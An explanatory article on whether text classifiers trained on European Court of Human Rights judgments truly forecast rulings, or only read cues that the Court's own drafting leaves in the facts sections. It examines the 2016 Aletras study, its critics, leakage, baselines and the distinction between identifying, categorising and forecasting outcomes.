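# Detecting When Text Classifiers Predict Institutional Decisions from the Decisions' Own Written Reasons

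## How court decisions become data for text classifiers

A text classifier is a program that reads a text and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. In research on courts, the text describes a legal case and the labels are the possible outcomes, such as "violation" and "no violation" of a human right. Political scientists were modelling judges' votes in the 1950s, using facts such as the seriousness of the crime, and in 1963 Lawlor speculated that computers would one day predict judicial decisions. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) recounts this history and makes the first large attempt to predict that court's decisions from the text of its cases. Other researchers have built similar programs for courts in France, Britain, Canada, India and Thailand. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement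 Forecasting for Pending Applications*, put the usual accuracy at about 80 percent, a figure they consider too optimistic.

Most of these classifiers take their input from the judgment, the document in which a court states the facts, its reasons and its decision. One example is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kenedi v. Hungary* (2009), about a historian's long struggle for access to state-security files. A researcher copies the numbered paragraphs that recount the events, gives them to the classifier and gets back a label, such as "violation". The researcher then checks the label against the Court's ruling, which appears a few pages later in the same document. If the two match, the classifier has "predicted" the result. But the people who wrote those paragraphs also drafted the ruling, so a match alone does not show whether the classifier picked up on the events themselves or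 on the way someone with a result in mind chose to describe them.

### From application to judgment

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty with 46 member states. Nearly all complaints come from individuals, who must first take their case through their own country's courts.

The first document is the application, which the applicant or a lawyer writes on the Court's form. Rule 47 of the European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025) requires it to include a concise statement of the facts, the alleged violations and the applicant's compliance with the conditions for bringing a case. The applicant may add up to 20 pages and must attach copies of the domestic decisions. Rule 33 gives the public access to papers like these unless the President of the Chamber restricts it, but a reader has to request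 the file through an online form on the Court's *Archives* page.

Next the Court checks whether the application is admissible. A single judge can reject one that plainly fails, for instance because it arrived too late, and the Court sends the applicant a decision with summary reasons. Most cases end here. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), single judges rejected or struck out 27,488 of the 38,573 applications the Court decided that year, and only 7,011 ended in a judgment. Aletras and colleagues point out that nobody can analyse the text of cases the Court does not report, so a classifier trained on judgments learns from a small and unusual subset of applications. The Court's public database, HUDOC, does hold some inadmissibility decisions by committees of three judges and chambers of seven.

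If the application is not rejected, the Court may give notice of it to the accused state. The first document the public sees is the communicated case, in which the Court summarizes the facts as the applicant describes them and puts questions to the government. The Court publishes these documents on HUDOC, where the series begins in 2000. In the Hungarian case of Arki, communicated in June 2014, the Court asked whether cramped prison conditions had amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. Such a question shows which right is at stake but not how the Court will answer. Medvedeva and colleagues estimate that the Court communicates 15 to 20 percent of applications, and complaints that repeat a familiar issue often get no communicated case.

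The government then files observations with the Court, and the applicant replies and makes any claim for compensation. These papers are also open on request, except for those from settlement negotiations. This stage can start more than two years after the application is lodged. Agence Europe's *European Court of Human Rights questions Russian government on two important cases* (2025) describes an application that a Ukrainian human rights group lodged in January 2023 about ten Ukrainian children in care in Crimea. The Court communicated it to Russia in March 2025, and Russia had until 31 July to respond. Outsiders seldom see a whole file, but a book from the Dutch publisher Ars Aequi reproduces documents from a lawyer's file, from the application form to extracts from the judgment, including a request for a longer deadline.

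The judgment comes last. One judge, the judge rapporteur, takes charge of the case with help from the Registry, the Court's permanent staff of lawyers, administrators and translators. Ezgi Yildiz reports in the book chapter *Inside the Court*, which draws on interviews from 2014 and 2015, that the Registry always writes the facts of the case and that the judges of a chamber receive a draft judgment before they deliberate. They discuss it and take a preliminary vote, and the clerks revise the text. There is usually no second deliberation, because the judges generally approve the draft. So the staff write the facts before the judges decide, but alongside a proposed decision that the judges mostly adopt. Deliberations are secret, so an outsider cannot tell how far the final wording departs from the draft.

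Researchers use judgments mainly because the Court publishes them on HUDOC, where they are free to download. Aletras and colleagues say they worked from judgments because they had no access to applications or briefs. The archives hold 1,088,374 cases, and members of the public made 379 requests to consult them in 2025. Getting permission for one file at a time is an impractical way to collect the thousands of texts that a classifier needs. Language is a further obstacle, because Rule 34 lets people apply in an official language of any member state, whereas the Court gives its judgments in English or French.

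### What each part of a judgment reveals

Judgments of this Court have a regular layout, which makes them easy to split into parts. The table below lists the parts as Aletras and colleagues describe them, and its last column adds what a classifier could learn from each about the result.

| Part | Content | What it reveals about the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure | The route of the case through the Court, with details of the applicant | No ruling, though the name of the accused state is a hint, since some states have a record of violating particular rights |
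| Circumstances of the case | The events and the domestic proceedings, in the Court's wording | No ruling, but the choice and emphasis of facts may lean towards one |
| Relevant law | Domestic law and international texts other than the Convention | At most a hint at which legal questions the Court took up |
| Parties' submissions | A summary of each side's legal arguments | The points in dispute |
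| Merits | The Court's own reasoning | Normally the conclusion itself, along with the case for it |
| Operative provisions | The ruling | Everything |

The "circumstances" are what would ordinarily be called the facts section, although the Court puts the relevant law under the same heading. The parties' submissions and the merits form a section headed "The law".

A missing section can also be a clue to the outcome. If only non-violations lacked a law section, for example, a program could classify those cases correctly by noticing the gap. In the data of Aletras and colleagues, 162 of the 250 cases on Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, had no law section. They attribute this to cases that the Court found inadmissible, which count as non-violations. That can explain at most 125 of the 162, because the researchers picked 125 violations and 125 non-violations, so at least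 37 must have been violations. The script that divided the text probably failed to find some of the headings.

### From judgments to a dataset

Medvedeva and colleagues downloaded the English-language documents from HUDOC and used the application number to link each communicated case to its later judgment or decision. They then extracted the facts section as input and the conclusion as the label. The conclusion is easier to extract because the Court records it for each judgment in a separate HUDOC field, which it also uses to compile its yearly table of violations.

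A script finds the facts section by looking for the headings around it, which works as long as the headings stay the same. A committee judgment against Türkiye that the European Court of Human Rights (2025) adopted on 25 November opens its numbered text with "Subject matter of the case", so a script that expects the older headings could miss the facts section or cut it in the wrong place. Ending the section too late is worse for the evaluator, because it can leave some of the Court's reasoning in the input.

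Researchers must also decide how to label each case. Aletras and colleagues labelled cases by whether the Court had found a violation of one particular article. Medvedeva and colleagues labelled a case "violation" if the Court found a breach of any article, even if the applicant lost on four complaints and won only on a fifth. They labelled applications that the Court had rejected on their merits "no violation", reasoning that these were just clearer cases of no violation.

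The researcher then divides the cases into a training set, from which the program learns, and a test set of unseen cases, on which the researcher measures its performance. Otherwise, a program could score well by memorizing the answers. Aletras and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the cases into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test. This method mixes old and new cases. Medvedeva and colleagues divided by date instead. In one of their setups, the training cases were decided by the end of 2019 and the 509 test cases dated from 2020, which is closer to predicting future decisions. Even with a split by date, however, the facts section of a 2020 judgment still comes from a document that contains the ruling.

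### How a classifier turns text into a label

The simplest classifiers work with n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. "Prosecutor" is a 1-gram and "public prosecutor" is a 2-gram. Aletras and colleagues took the 2,000 most frequent n-grams of up to four words and represented each text by how often each one occurred. This representation discards word order beyond those short sequences.

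A linear classifier attaches a weight to every n-gram and adds up

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

where x is the frequency of an n-gram in the text, w is its weight and b is a constant. If the score is above zero, the label is "violation"; if below, "no violation". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "not enforced" has a weight of 2 and occurs three times, that "democratic society" has a weight of −1.5 and occurs once, and that b is −1. The score is 6 − 1.5 − 1 = 3.5, so the label is "violation". The program learns the weights from the training set. Both teams used a support vector machine, which chooses them so as to leave the widest possible gap between the two groups of cases, with some tolerance for cases on the wrong side.

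Anyone can list the largest weights and see which phrases most affect the predicted labels. This helps an auditor, because a phrase the Court uses to announce results would stand out in the list. A large weight means that a phrase was associated with one result in the training cases, not necessarily that it caused the result.

Transformer classifiers, of which BERT is the best-known early example, lack that transparency but capture more of the context. They break the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each as a list of numbers. Each layer of the model adjusts these numbers based on the other tokens, so "dismissed" can have a different representation after "the court" than after "the employer". Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text, and researchers then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on labelled cases.

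Court decisions can be too long for a classifier to process whole. BERT takes at most 512 tokens, while the facts sections in Medvedeva and colleagues' data averaged about 2,000 words. One of their models processed the first eight facts separately, at 128 tokens each, and combined the results. This still covered less than half of an average facts section, and they note that the opening paragraphs tend to deal more with procedure and the applicant than with the alleged violation.

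### How researchers score the labels

Accuracy is the share of cases with the right label. It is easy to understand and easy to misread, because it depends on how common each result is. Take an invented test set of 100 cases, of which 80 are violations:

| | Classifier: violation | Classifier: no violation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court: violation | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Court: no violation | 12 | 8 | 20 |

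The classifier is right 72 + 8 = 80 times, an accuracy of 80 percent. A rule that always predicts "violation", whatever the text, is also 80 percent accurate. This rule is the majority baseline, the simplest kind of no-model baseline.

Macro-F1 distinguishes the classifier from the rule that always answers "violation". For each label, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of cases with that true label that it identifies. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. For "violation", precision is 72/84 and recall is 72/80, so F1 is 0.88. For "no violation", precision is 8/16 and recall is 8/20, so F1 is 0.44. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.66. The rule has an F1 of 0.89 for "violation" and 0 for "no violation", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. The classifier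 has therefore learned something that its accuracy doesn't show.

The majority baseline varies widely between datasets on this one court. Aletras and colleagues balanced their cases, so their baseline is 50 percent. In the 2020 test set of Medvedeva and colleagues, 342 of 509 cases were violations, so the baseline is 67 percent. Of the judgments the Court delivered in 2025, 816 found at least one violation and 80 found none, so always answering "violation" would have been right about 91 percent of the time. An accuracy of 80 percent would be well above the baseline on the first set, modestly above it on the second, and below it on the third.

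## Whether a judgment's account of the facts can stand in for the parties' papers

Forecasting a ruling of the European Court of Human Rights requires documents written before it, such as the application and the parties' briefs. Aletras and colleagues lacked access to these, so they assumed that parts of the published judgment resemble the parties' papers closely enough to replace them in an experiment. They called the judgment a "(crude) proxy" and asked for more evidence that the resemblance holds. They reported an average accuracy of 79 percent on balanced cases, where guessing gets 50 percent, and some journalists took this to mean that a computer could foresee the court's rulings. How far the result applies to future cases depends on whether the assumption is correct.

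### The experiment

The researchers chose three articles of the Convention because these had the most cases that a script could collect. They used 250 cases under Article 3, 80 under Article 6 (the right to a fair trial) and 254 under Article 8 (respect for private and family life, home and correspondence). For each article they kept every English-language case in the smaller class and drew the same number at random from the larger one, so half of the 584 cases are violations. They removed the operative provisions and reasoned that the classifier would then have no information about the outcome.

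Besides n-grams, they gave the classifier "topics", which are groups of n-grams that tend to occur in the same cases. To build them, they listed how often each of the 2,000 most common n-grams occurs in each case. They then measured the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is high when two n-grams are frequent in the same cases and rare in the same cases. A clustering program used these similarities to sort each n-gram into exactly one of 30 groups. One Article 3 topic contains "prison", "detainee", "overcrowding" and "food". With topics, the classifier has to learn 30 weights instead of 2,000, which helps when there are so few cases.

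They trained a linear support vector machine separately on each part of the judgment. The table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over the ten test folds of the cross-validation.

| Input | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure | 67 | 81 | 71 | 73 |
| Circumstances | 68 | 82 | 77 | 76 |
| Relevant law | 68 | 78 | 72 | 73 |
| Circumstances and relevant law | 70 | 80 | 68 | 73 |
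| The law (submissions and merits) | 56 | 68 | 62 | 62 |
| Full case | 70 | 82 | 72 | 75 |
| Topics | 78 | 81 | 76 | 78 |
| Topics and circumstances | 75 | 84 | 78 | 79 |

The last column is a plain mean of the three articles, so Article 6 gets a third of the weight although it has only 80 cases. If every case counts equally, the best combination gets about 78 percent and the circumstances alone about 74. The Article 6 scores are also noisy. Each test part held eight cases, and accuracy on the circumstances varied between parts with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so gaps of two or three points between rows could easily be chance. Only the law section, at 62 percent, clearly differs from the others.

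Some of what the classifier learned is clearly about the cases themselves. Under Article 3, a topic on long prison sentences counted towards "no violation", which fits the Court's usual view that such sentences do not breach the article. Under Article 6, topics on domestic judgments that the state had failed to enforce counted towards "violation". An applicant's own papers would also contain this information, so the classifier would probably keep some of its accuracy if it used pre-decision documents instead.

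### The argument for the substitution

Aletras and colleagues' defence of their proxy comes down to one main premise and three reasons for believing it:

- **Main premise:** parts of a judgment, above all the circumstances, are similar enough to applications and briefs for a result on one to bear on the other.
- **Domestic findings:** the Court has limited powers to find facts and in most cases adopts the account of the domestic courts.
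- **Neutrality:** the Court cannot openly admit bias, so it has to frame the facts impartially and is unlikely to leave out a crucial event.
- **Agreement:** the parties seldom dispute the facts in the summary, only their legal significance.

They also conceded that the Court's wording might be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome" and that their three reasons do not rule out subtler forms of bias.

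Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, object mainly that the Court releases the circumstances together with the ruling, so the classifier finds a correlation between two parts of one document. They compare this to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal yesterday from a nutritional analysis of what was on the judge's plate at breakfast. They acknowledge that Aletras and colleagues repeatedly admit the problem, but complain that readers cannot tell when the circumstances are neutral or how closely they follow earlier records.

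The point about domestic courts is the best of the three reasons. If the Court only repeated an account that existed before the application, the classifier could pick up little from the later ruling. But the Court still has to choose which findings to repeat. Pasquale and Cashwell distinguish highlighting favourable facts (cherry-picking) from leaving out unfavourable ones (lemon-dropping). The Court's limited fact-finding powers prevent neither.

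Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain why the choice of facts is tied to the result even when the drafter is honest. A court is concerned only with facts that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant, and settling which rules are relevant is part of deciding the case. They quote Tippett and colleagues, who in 2021 described the facts in judgments as "highly selective summaries of the original case record". Medvedeva and McBride also mention witnesses who change their account at a hearing and judges who must decide which side to believe. These points apply less here, because they matter most in lower courts, and other judges have usually settled such disputes before an application reaches the Court in Strasbourg.

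A summary of the facts can be neutral in tone and still hint at the outcome through how much space it gives each matter. Suppose a prisoner complains that his cell was overcrowded, cold and dirty. If the draft judgment finds a violation because of the overcrowding, its facts section needs the floor area, the number of inmates and the dates, while the cold may get half a sentence. If the draft finds no violation, the drafter may spend more words on the hours of exercise and the repairs to the heating. Both versions could be true and fair, but an n-gram classifier works from word frequencies, so it is sensitive to the difference in emphasis.

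Pasquale and Cashwell argue that a court unable to admit bias has a reason to avoid openness that would help researchers understand its decisions. This seems to me a good objection to inferring judges' motives from their judgments but a weak one about leakage, because a court that hid its leanings perfectly would leave the classifier nothing to find.

The claim that the parties agree on the facts has little support. Aletras and colleagues cite "a cursory examination of many ECtHR cases", but this means they read judgments, in which the Court itself summarizes the parties' arguments. The parties also made their submissions before the final facts section existed, so each side may accept every sentence in it and still have given a quite different account earlier. Medvedeva and McBride describe how each side refines and expands its account to answer the other's. Pasquale and Cashwell similarly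 argue that a forecaster would need to know how the parties characterized the facts before the Court wrote its version.

Even an unbiased facts section can contain information that the application lacks. An application gives one side, but Medvedeva and colleagues note that the facts section of a judgment is written after the investigation and includes the state's side as well. If the government's observations reveal that prosecutors reopened an inquiry, a careful drafter will include this, and the classifier will benefit from information that the applicant's lawyer did not have when filing. This could make the task easier for the classifier than for anyone working from the application.

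Aletras and colleagues offer a weaker, conditional reading of their work, in which the method can be used to predict outcomes from applications and briefs if those texts are similar enough to judgments. I think this is about as much as the design supports. But even a high score on judgments is not evidence that the texts are similar enough.

Two of Pasquale and Cashwell's other objections are weaker. They suggest that with enough variables some will match the outcome by chance, and that data on the judges' shirt buttons might have added the same 29 points over guessing. Cross-validation largely deals with this, because a chance pattern in 225 training cases on Article 3 would seldom hold in the 25 unseen ones. It does nothing against leakage, because the Court drafts the training and test judgments in the same way, so a cue that gives away the result in one set will do so in the other. Pasquale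 and Cashwell also find it strange that the researchers used only English texts, about a third of the Court's decisions, when the method ignores meaning. But a classifier that counts words needs its texts to share a vocabulary.

### Outcome statements left in the input

Cutting the operative provisions did not remove every statement of the result. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, the input still contained arguments of the Court that referred to the outcome, which made the performance look better than it was. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, give the example of *Palau-Martinez v. France*, where paragraph 50, in the legal reasoning, begins "The Court has found a violation of Articles 8 and 14". A classifier that receives this sentence can predict the violation without using the facts.

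The law section and the full case were obviously exposed to this. It is less clear whether the headline figure was, because that depends on where the topics came from. Pasquale and Cashwell take it that the researchers built them from whole opinions, and the word lists seem to fit:

- The Article 3 topic with the largest weight for "violation" includes "damage", "claimed", "compensation" and "pecuniary". The Court normally considers compensation only once it has found a violation, and it does so in the law section. The words could also come from applicants' lawsuits at home, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.
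- The topic on prison conditions includes "admissibility merit", which looks like what remains of a heading in the law section.
- An Article 8 topic that counted strongly towards "violation" consists mostly of fragments such as "interest national security" and "law democratic society". These come from the clause of Article 8 that lists the permitted grounds for interfering with private life, which the Court usually quotes when it starts its legal analysis.

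I suspect the 79 percent partly reflects the Court's legal text. The 76 percent for the circumstances is the better estimate of how accurately outcomes could be predicted from the facts section alone, assuming the script extracted that section correctly.

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling redid the experiment without the law section, the separate opinions and the judges' names. The application numbers of the 2016 cases were unavailable, so they could not reproduce the results exactly and collected their own 1,942 cases on the same three articles. Their features were n-grams, and most setups gave more weight to phrases that few other cases contain. For each article they tried thousands of settings on several portions of the text and kept the best combination. The facts section alone worked best for Article 3, and the facts with the procedure worked best for Articles 6 and 8. The table shows accuracy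 in percent.

| Setup | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aletras and colleagues, topics and circumstances | 75 | 84 | 78 | 79 |
| Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, years mixed | 80 | 80 | 72 | 77 |
| Years mixed, fewer training cases | 78 | 78 | 72 | 76 |
| Trained up to 2013, tested on 2014–2015 | 72 | 64 | 69 | 68 |
| Trained up to 2013, tested on 2016–2017 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 66 |
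| Trained up to 2005, tested on 2016–2017 | 69 | 59 | 46 | 58 |

The cases, the features and the tuning all changed at once, so the drop from 79 to 77 does not measure the size of the leak. The score for Article 3 rose by five points, while the score for Article 8 fell by six.

Choosing the best of thousands of settings could also inflate the cross-validated scores, because the researchers used the same cases to choose the settings and to compute the scores. They tested the classifiers on several thousand violation cases left over from balancing the classes. The classifiers labelled 81, 75 and 65 percent of these correctly for Articles 3, 6 and 8, against 81, 76 and 66 percent of the violations in cross-validation, so the tuning doesn't seem to have inflated the scores much.

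Splitting the cases by date made a much bigger difference, roughly ten points. The smaller training set explains only about one of those points, as the third row shows. The final row is harder to interpret. Training only on cases up to 2005 left as few as 112 examples for Article 3, and the 46 percent for Article 8 comes from 56 test cases.

The corrected experiment still depends on the proxy, with a new defence. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling argued that the facts are available years before the judgment, because the Court sets them out when it communicates the case to the government, and that they don't change in the meantime. This is hard to reconcile with the later observation by Medvedeva and colleagues that the communicated case gives the applicant's account and the judgment adds the state's. When they compared the communicated and final versions of the facts for the same cases, the communicated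 version was much harder to classify.

### Cases without a law section

The second fault in the 2016 data is that many cases had no law section. Besides the 162 Article 3 cases already mentioned, 52 of the 80 Article 6 cases and 146 of the 254 Article 8 cases lacked one. In total, the researchers had no law text for 360 of their 584 cases, or 62 percent.

Inadmissible cases, the explanation Aletras and colleagues gave, cannot account for all the missing sections. At least 37 violation cases lack the section under Article 3, and the same subtraction gives at least 12 (52 − 40) under Article 6 and 19 (146 − 127) under Article 8. The explanation also conflicts with their own statements that inadmissible cases go unreported and that all their cases had passed the first admissibility stage.

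What could a classifier learn from such a gap? Suppose the explanation is as close to true as the numbers allow, with every non-violation lacking the section and only the minimum number of violations. Then consider a rule that answers "no violation" when the section is missing and "violation" when it is there:

- Article 3: right in 125 + 88 = 213 of 250 cases, or 85 percent
- Article 6: right in 40 + 28 = 68 of 80 cases, or 85 percent
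- Article 8: right in 127 + 108 = 235 of 254 cases, or 93 percent

This rule would score higher than every result in the 2016 paper without using the text of any case. A linear classifier could easily learn it, because a missing law section gives every n-gram a frequency of zero, so any phrase common in law sections would separate the two groups.

But the classifier trained on the law section got only 56, 68 and 62 percent. It would probably have exploited the gaps if it could, so these scores suggest that the gaps were spread much more evenly between the classes. For the rule to score only 56 percent on Article 3, about 74 of the 162 cases without the section would have to be violations. So the script's failure to find the headings was probably the main cause of the gaps, and inadmissible cases a smaller one.

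In this dataset, the missing sections probably did more to lower the law score than to leak the answer. The classifier had no text to use for 62 percent of the cases, so it could only give them all the same label. In another dataset, the same fault could produce a very high but meaningless score. Missing sections can also affect other inputs. Aletras and colleagues represented the full case by averaging the frequencies of its parts, so an empty part would shift the whole average. Researchers can easily check for this problem by counting the missing sections separately for each label and reporting the accuracy of the missing-section rule as a no-model baseline.

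### What the scores say about how judges decide

Legal formalists hold that judges reach their decisions by applying legal rules to the facts, while legal realists hold that in hard cases the rules often don't settle the matter and judges respond mainly to the facts. Aletras and colleagues saw some support for realism in their results, because the circumstances section predicted the outcome better than the law section, 76 percent against 62. They cautioned that the circumstances section is not a neutral statement of the facts and that a sophisticated formalist might interpret the results differently.

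I think the inference fails even as a tentative one. It assumes that the facts influenced the decision. If the drafter selected and worded the facts to suit a proposed ruling, that ruling partly shaped the facts section, which will then predict the outcome well whether judges are realists or formalists. Pasquale and Cashwell suggest that the study may rest on a version of the hypothesis it is supposed to support. They also note that some realists expect judges to be good at hiding what influenced them, which makes the judgment an odd place to look for it.

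The 62 percent for the law section is also unreliable, because the classifier had no law text for most of its cases. The remaining results don't fit that interpretation either. Classifiers reached 73 percent accuracy on the relevant law, which consists of statutes and treaties, only three points below the result for the circumstances. They also reached 73 percent on the procedure section, which gives details of the applicant and the route of the case. If accuracy measured what judges respond to, judges would care about the procedural history almost as much as about the events.

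A formalist would also expect decisions to depend on the facts. Each classifier covers a single article, so the main legal rule is the same in every case, and a judge who applied it mechanically would reach different outcomes mostly because the facts differed. Pasquale and Cashwell call the finding that facts matter "rather trivial", since a court that ignored them would be arbitrary.

Both the researchers and their critics recognize a selection effect. Cases with a clear legal answer tend to end in the domestic courts or at the admissibility stage. Those that reach a judgment are more likely to involve arguable law, so they would look more "realist" than disputes in general.

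### How the press reported it

University College London's press release, *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), opened with the 79 percent figure and suggested that the Court's judges are "realists". In the release, Vasileios Lampos, one of the researchers, said they would ideally have used the applications. But he described the texts they did use as "court-published summaries of these submissions", which treats as fact the paper's assumption that those texts resemble the submissions.

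The headlines went further. Legal Futures' *The robot judge* compared the result to a 2004 project in which a statistical model correctly predicted 75 percent of US Supreme Court cases, while leading academics predicted 59 percent. That model made its forecasts before the justices ruled, whereas the newer result came from classifying decided cases. BBC News asked whether AI could replace judges and lawyers. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence predicted case outcomes with 79% accuracy by analyzing fact portrayal* was more careful, and said the European Court of Human Rights might have tailored the facts section to reach a certain outcome.

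Nikolaos Aletras, who led the study, said in the press release that he did not see AI replacing judges, but that it could help to highlight the cases most likely to be violations. Pasquale and Cashwell object to this use in particular, because a court that prioritized applications this way might push people down the queue for reasons nobody could explain. The proxy problem is also at its worst here, because the Court would have to run the classifier on incoming applications, which give only the applicant's side, come in many languages and mostly end in rejection without a judgment. The 2016 classifier was not trained on any such applications.

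## Identifying, categorising and forecasting an outcome

The researchers behind the 2016 study and the journalists who covered it all used the word "predict", as do most people who have built court classifiers since. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, argue that the word covers three different tasks:

- Outcome identification is finding a decision that the text states.
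- Outcome categorisation is sorting decided cases by result, using text that the court wrote after the decision but without the stated result.
- Outcome forecasting is predicting a decision from information that existed before the court made it.

A program can identify, categorise or forecast the outcome of a case such as *Kenedi v. Hungary*, in which a historian sought access to state-security files. If the program receives the whole judgment and answers "violation", it has identified the outcome, because the judgment states it. If it receives only the paragraphs about the events, it is categorising. To forecast, it would need Kenedi's application or another document from before the ruling. The label is "violation" in all three tasks, and researchers compute accuracy in the same way, so a table of scores does not show which task a program performed.

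A lawyer can easily identify the outcome of one judgment, but automating the task is useful to a researcher with thousands. In *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues searched all the published rulings of the Dutch courts of first instance for eviction judgments, then identified the result of each one, to replace collection by hand. It was legitimate for their program to use the text of the ruling, because its task was to find the outcome stated there.

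### Two meanings of "prediction"

In machine learning, a model "predicts" whenever it assigns a label, even if the event is long past. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) gives the usual formula: the model receives the facts and returns a list of K zeros and ones, with an entry for each article of law, where 1 means that the court found a violation. The facts are the judge's own description of what happened, and the formula does not include time.

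Lawyers use "prediction" for future outcomes. Medvedeva and McBride point out that a lawyer who wants the result of a decided case can look it up. They hesitate to call even legal advice "prediction", because lawyers rarely give a plain win-or-lose answer or a percentage. The law may change, the court may reject the client's account, and new issues may come up during the proceedings.

Kazun (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Predict Judicial Decisions*, distinguishes "weak" and "strong" senses of prediction. A program predicts in the weak sense when it labels a test set of decided cases, and in the strong sense only when it forecasts rulings that judges have yet to make. Kazun does not consider the weak usage a mistake and mostly follows it in the review, but warns that accuracy on decided cases may not reflect how well the model would do on future ones.

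### Where well-known systems belong

A classifier tested on later cases is not forecasting if the text it reads comes from the judgments. Chalkidis and colleagues (2019) trained their classifiers on European Court of Human Rights cases up to 2013 and tested them on cases from 2014 to 2018, with a macro-F1 of 0.82 on whether the Court found any violation. They took the facts from the judgments, so for a test case from 2016 the classifiers read an account that the Court finished in 2016. Medvedeva and colleagues therefore class the study as categorising decided cases, and they class the 2020 study by three of their own team the same way.

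The 99 percent accuracy that Şulea and colleagues (2017) reported for French supreme court cases almost certainly did not come from forecasting, since Medvedeva and McBride found no forecasting study that scored above 79 percent. Whether the task was identification or categorisation depends on how much of the ruling remained in the input. A program that found the result in the text would score about that high, so an evaluator should first search the input for the ruling. The score alone doesn't prove the ruling is there, though, because very formulaic judgments might be just as easy to sort without it.

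The Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC) is a benchmark, a shared dataset on which researchers compare their models. It consists of judgments of the Supreme Court of India, and the task is to predict whether the appeal succeeded. The final decision is removed from each judgment, but the court's reasoning is kept. The text given to a model can therefore show the judges rejecting one argument after another before the model has to "predict" that the appeal failed. This still counts as categorisation, but it is close to identifying the outcome.

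*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (Nigam, Deroy and colleagues, 2024) cites a 94 percent agreement rate for legal experts on ILDC and concludes that language models have yet to match it. I am wary of treating this rate as the standard for forecasting. Lawyers who can read the court's reasoning should usually be able to tell who won, so their score is weak evidence of how well they would predict the outcome before the hearing.

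For a more realistic test, Nigam and colleagues used a program to label each sentence of the 34,816 judgments by its role and gave the models only some of the roles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, had an F1 score of 0.70 with the facts alone and 0.74 when it also received statutes, precedents, lower-court rulings and the parties' arguments. They describe the input as what is available when a case comes before the court, but the sentences come from the final judgment, even when they describe events and rulings that came before it. The program can also mislabel a sentence of reasoning as a fact, in which case the model receives it. The task is therefore still categorisation, although the input contains much less of the answer than in the original benchmark.

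CAIL2018, the main Chinese benchmark, has more than two million criminal cases, again with facts taken from the judgments. The labels include the charge and the prison term, so there are many more possible outcomes than winning or losing. But by the time a criminal court writes up the facts, it has already decided what the defendant did, which is often most of the dispute.

JURI Says, a website built by Medvedeva and colleagues, forecasts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Medvedeva (2022), in *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions*, presents it as a response to the finding that most systems cannot forecast decisions, although their makers claim they can. It uses communicated cases as input. Each month the system downloads new documents, retrains a linear support vector machine on cases decided up to the previous month, and labels the cases decided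 in the current one. It also highlights the sentences it associates most strongly with a violation or with no violation. Medvedeva and McBride report an accuracy of 75 percent, whereas the 2021 paper reports about 70 percent.

*JURI SAYS*, a review by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, describes the site of that name as it was in October 2021. Accuracy varied widely from month to month, and the site showed a prediction only once the judgment was out. The method would have let the team publish predictions for undecided cases. That would have been more convincing, because visitors could have checked that each prediction came before the judgment. The site also can't help someone deciding whether to apply to the Court, because no case has been communicated at that point.

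### Twelve papers out of 171

Medvedeva and McBride surveyed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 to see how many of them forecast anything. They included only papers in English with experiments on court decisions, and judged each one by its own description of its data. Only 12, or about 7 percent, used data suitable for predicting a decision. Seven of these used text:

| Input | Papers | What they predicted |
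| --- | --- | --- |
| Communicated cases | 2 | Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights |
| Lower-court decisions | 2 | German tax appeals; appeals in Brazilian federal courts |
| One side's claims, complaint or brief | 3 | Civil cases in the United States |
| Coded variables instead of case text | 5 | US Supreme Court rulings (3 papers); asylum decisions; damages after fatal car accidents |

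Another three papers might qualify, but their data is private. One of them uses the value of the claim, which could be the sum the claimant asked for or the sum that emerged during the proceedings. A forecaster would have only the first, and the variable's name doesn't show which sum it records. Medvedeva and McBride also describe a system that "predicts" fair-trial rulings with a decision tree, but its users must first answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority.

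The 12 suitable papers report scores of 56 to 79 percent, while many of the others report more than 90. Among the seven of the 12 that used text, only JURI Says exceeded 70 percent accuracy. This gap is too rough to measure leakage, because some of the 12 papers report an F1 score or a correlation coefficient instead of accuracy, and the courts differ in how often the most common outcome occurs. To find out how much the wording of a judgment helps, a researcher has to test the same cases with text from the judgment and with text written before it.

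The 7 percent figure counts papers, and papers that use the same dataset share its faults. China accounts for 78 of the 171 papers and the European Court of Human Rights for at least 27, so a few choices by the people who built the datasets probably explain much of the result. This doesn't make the problem smaller, but better benchmarks could change the figure quickly.

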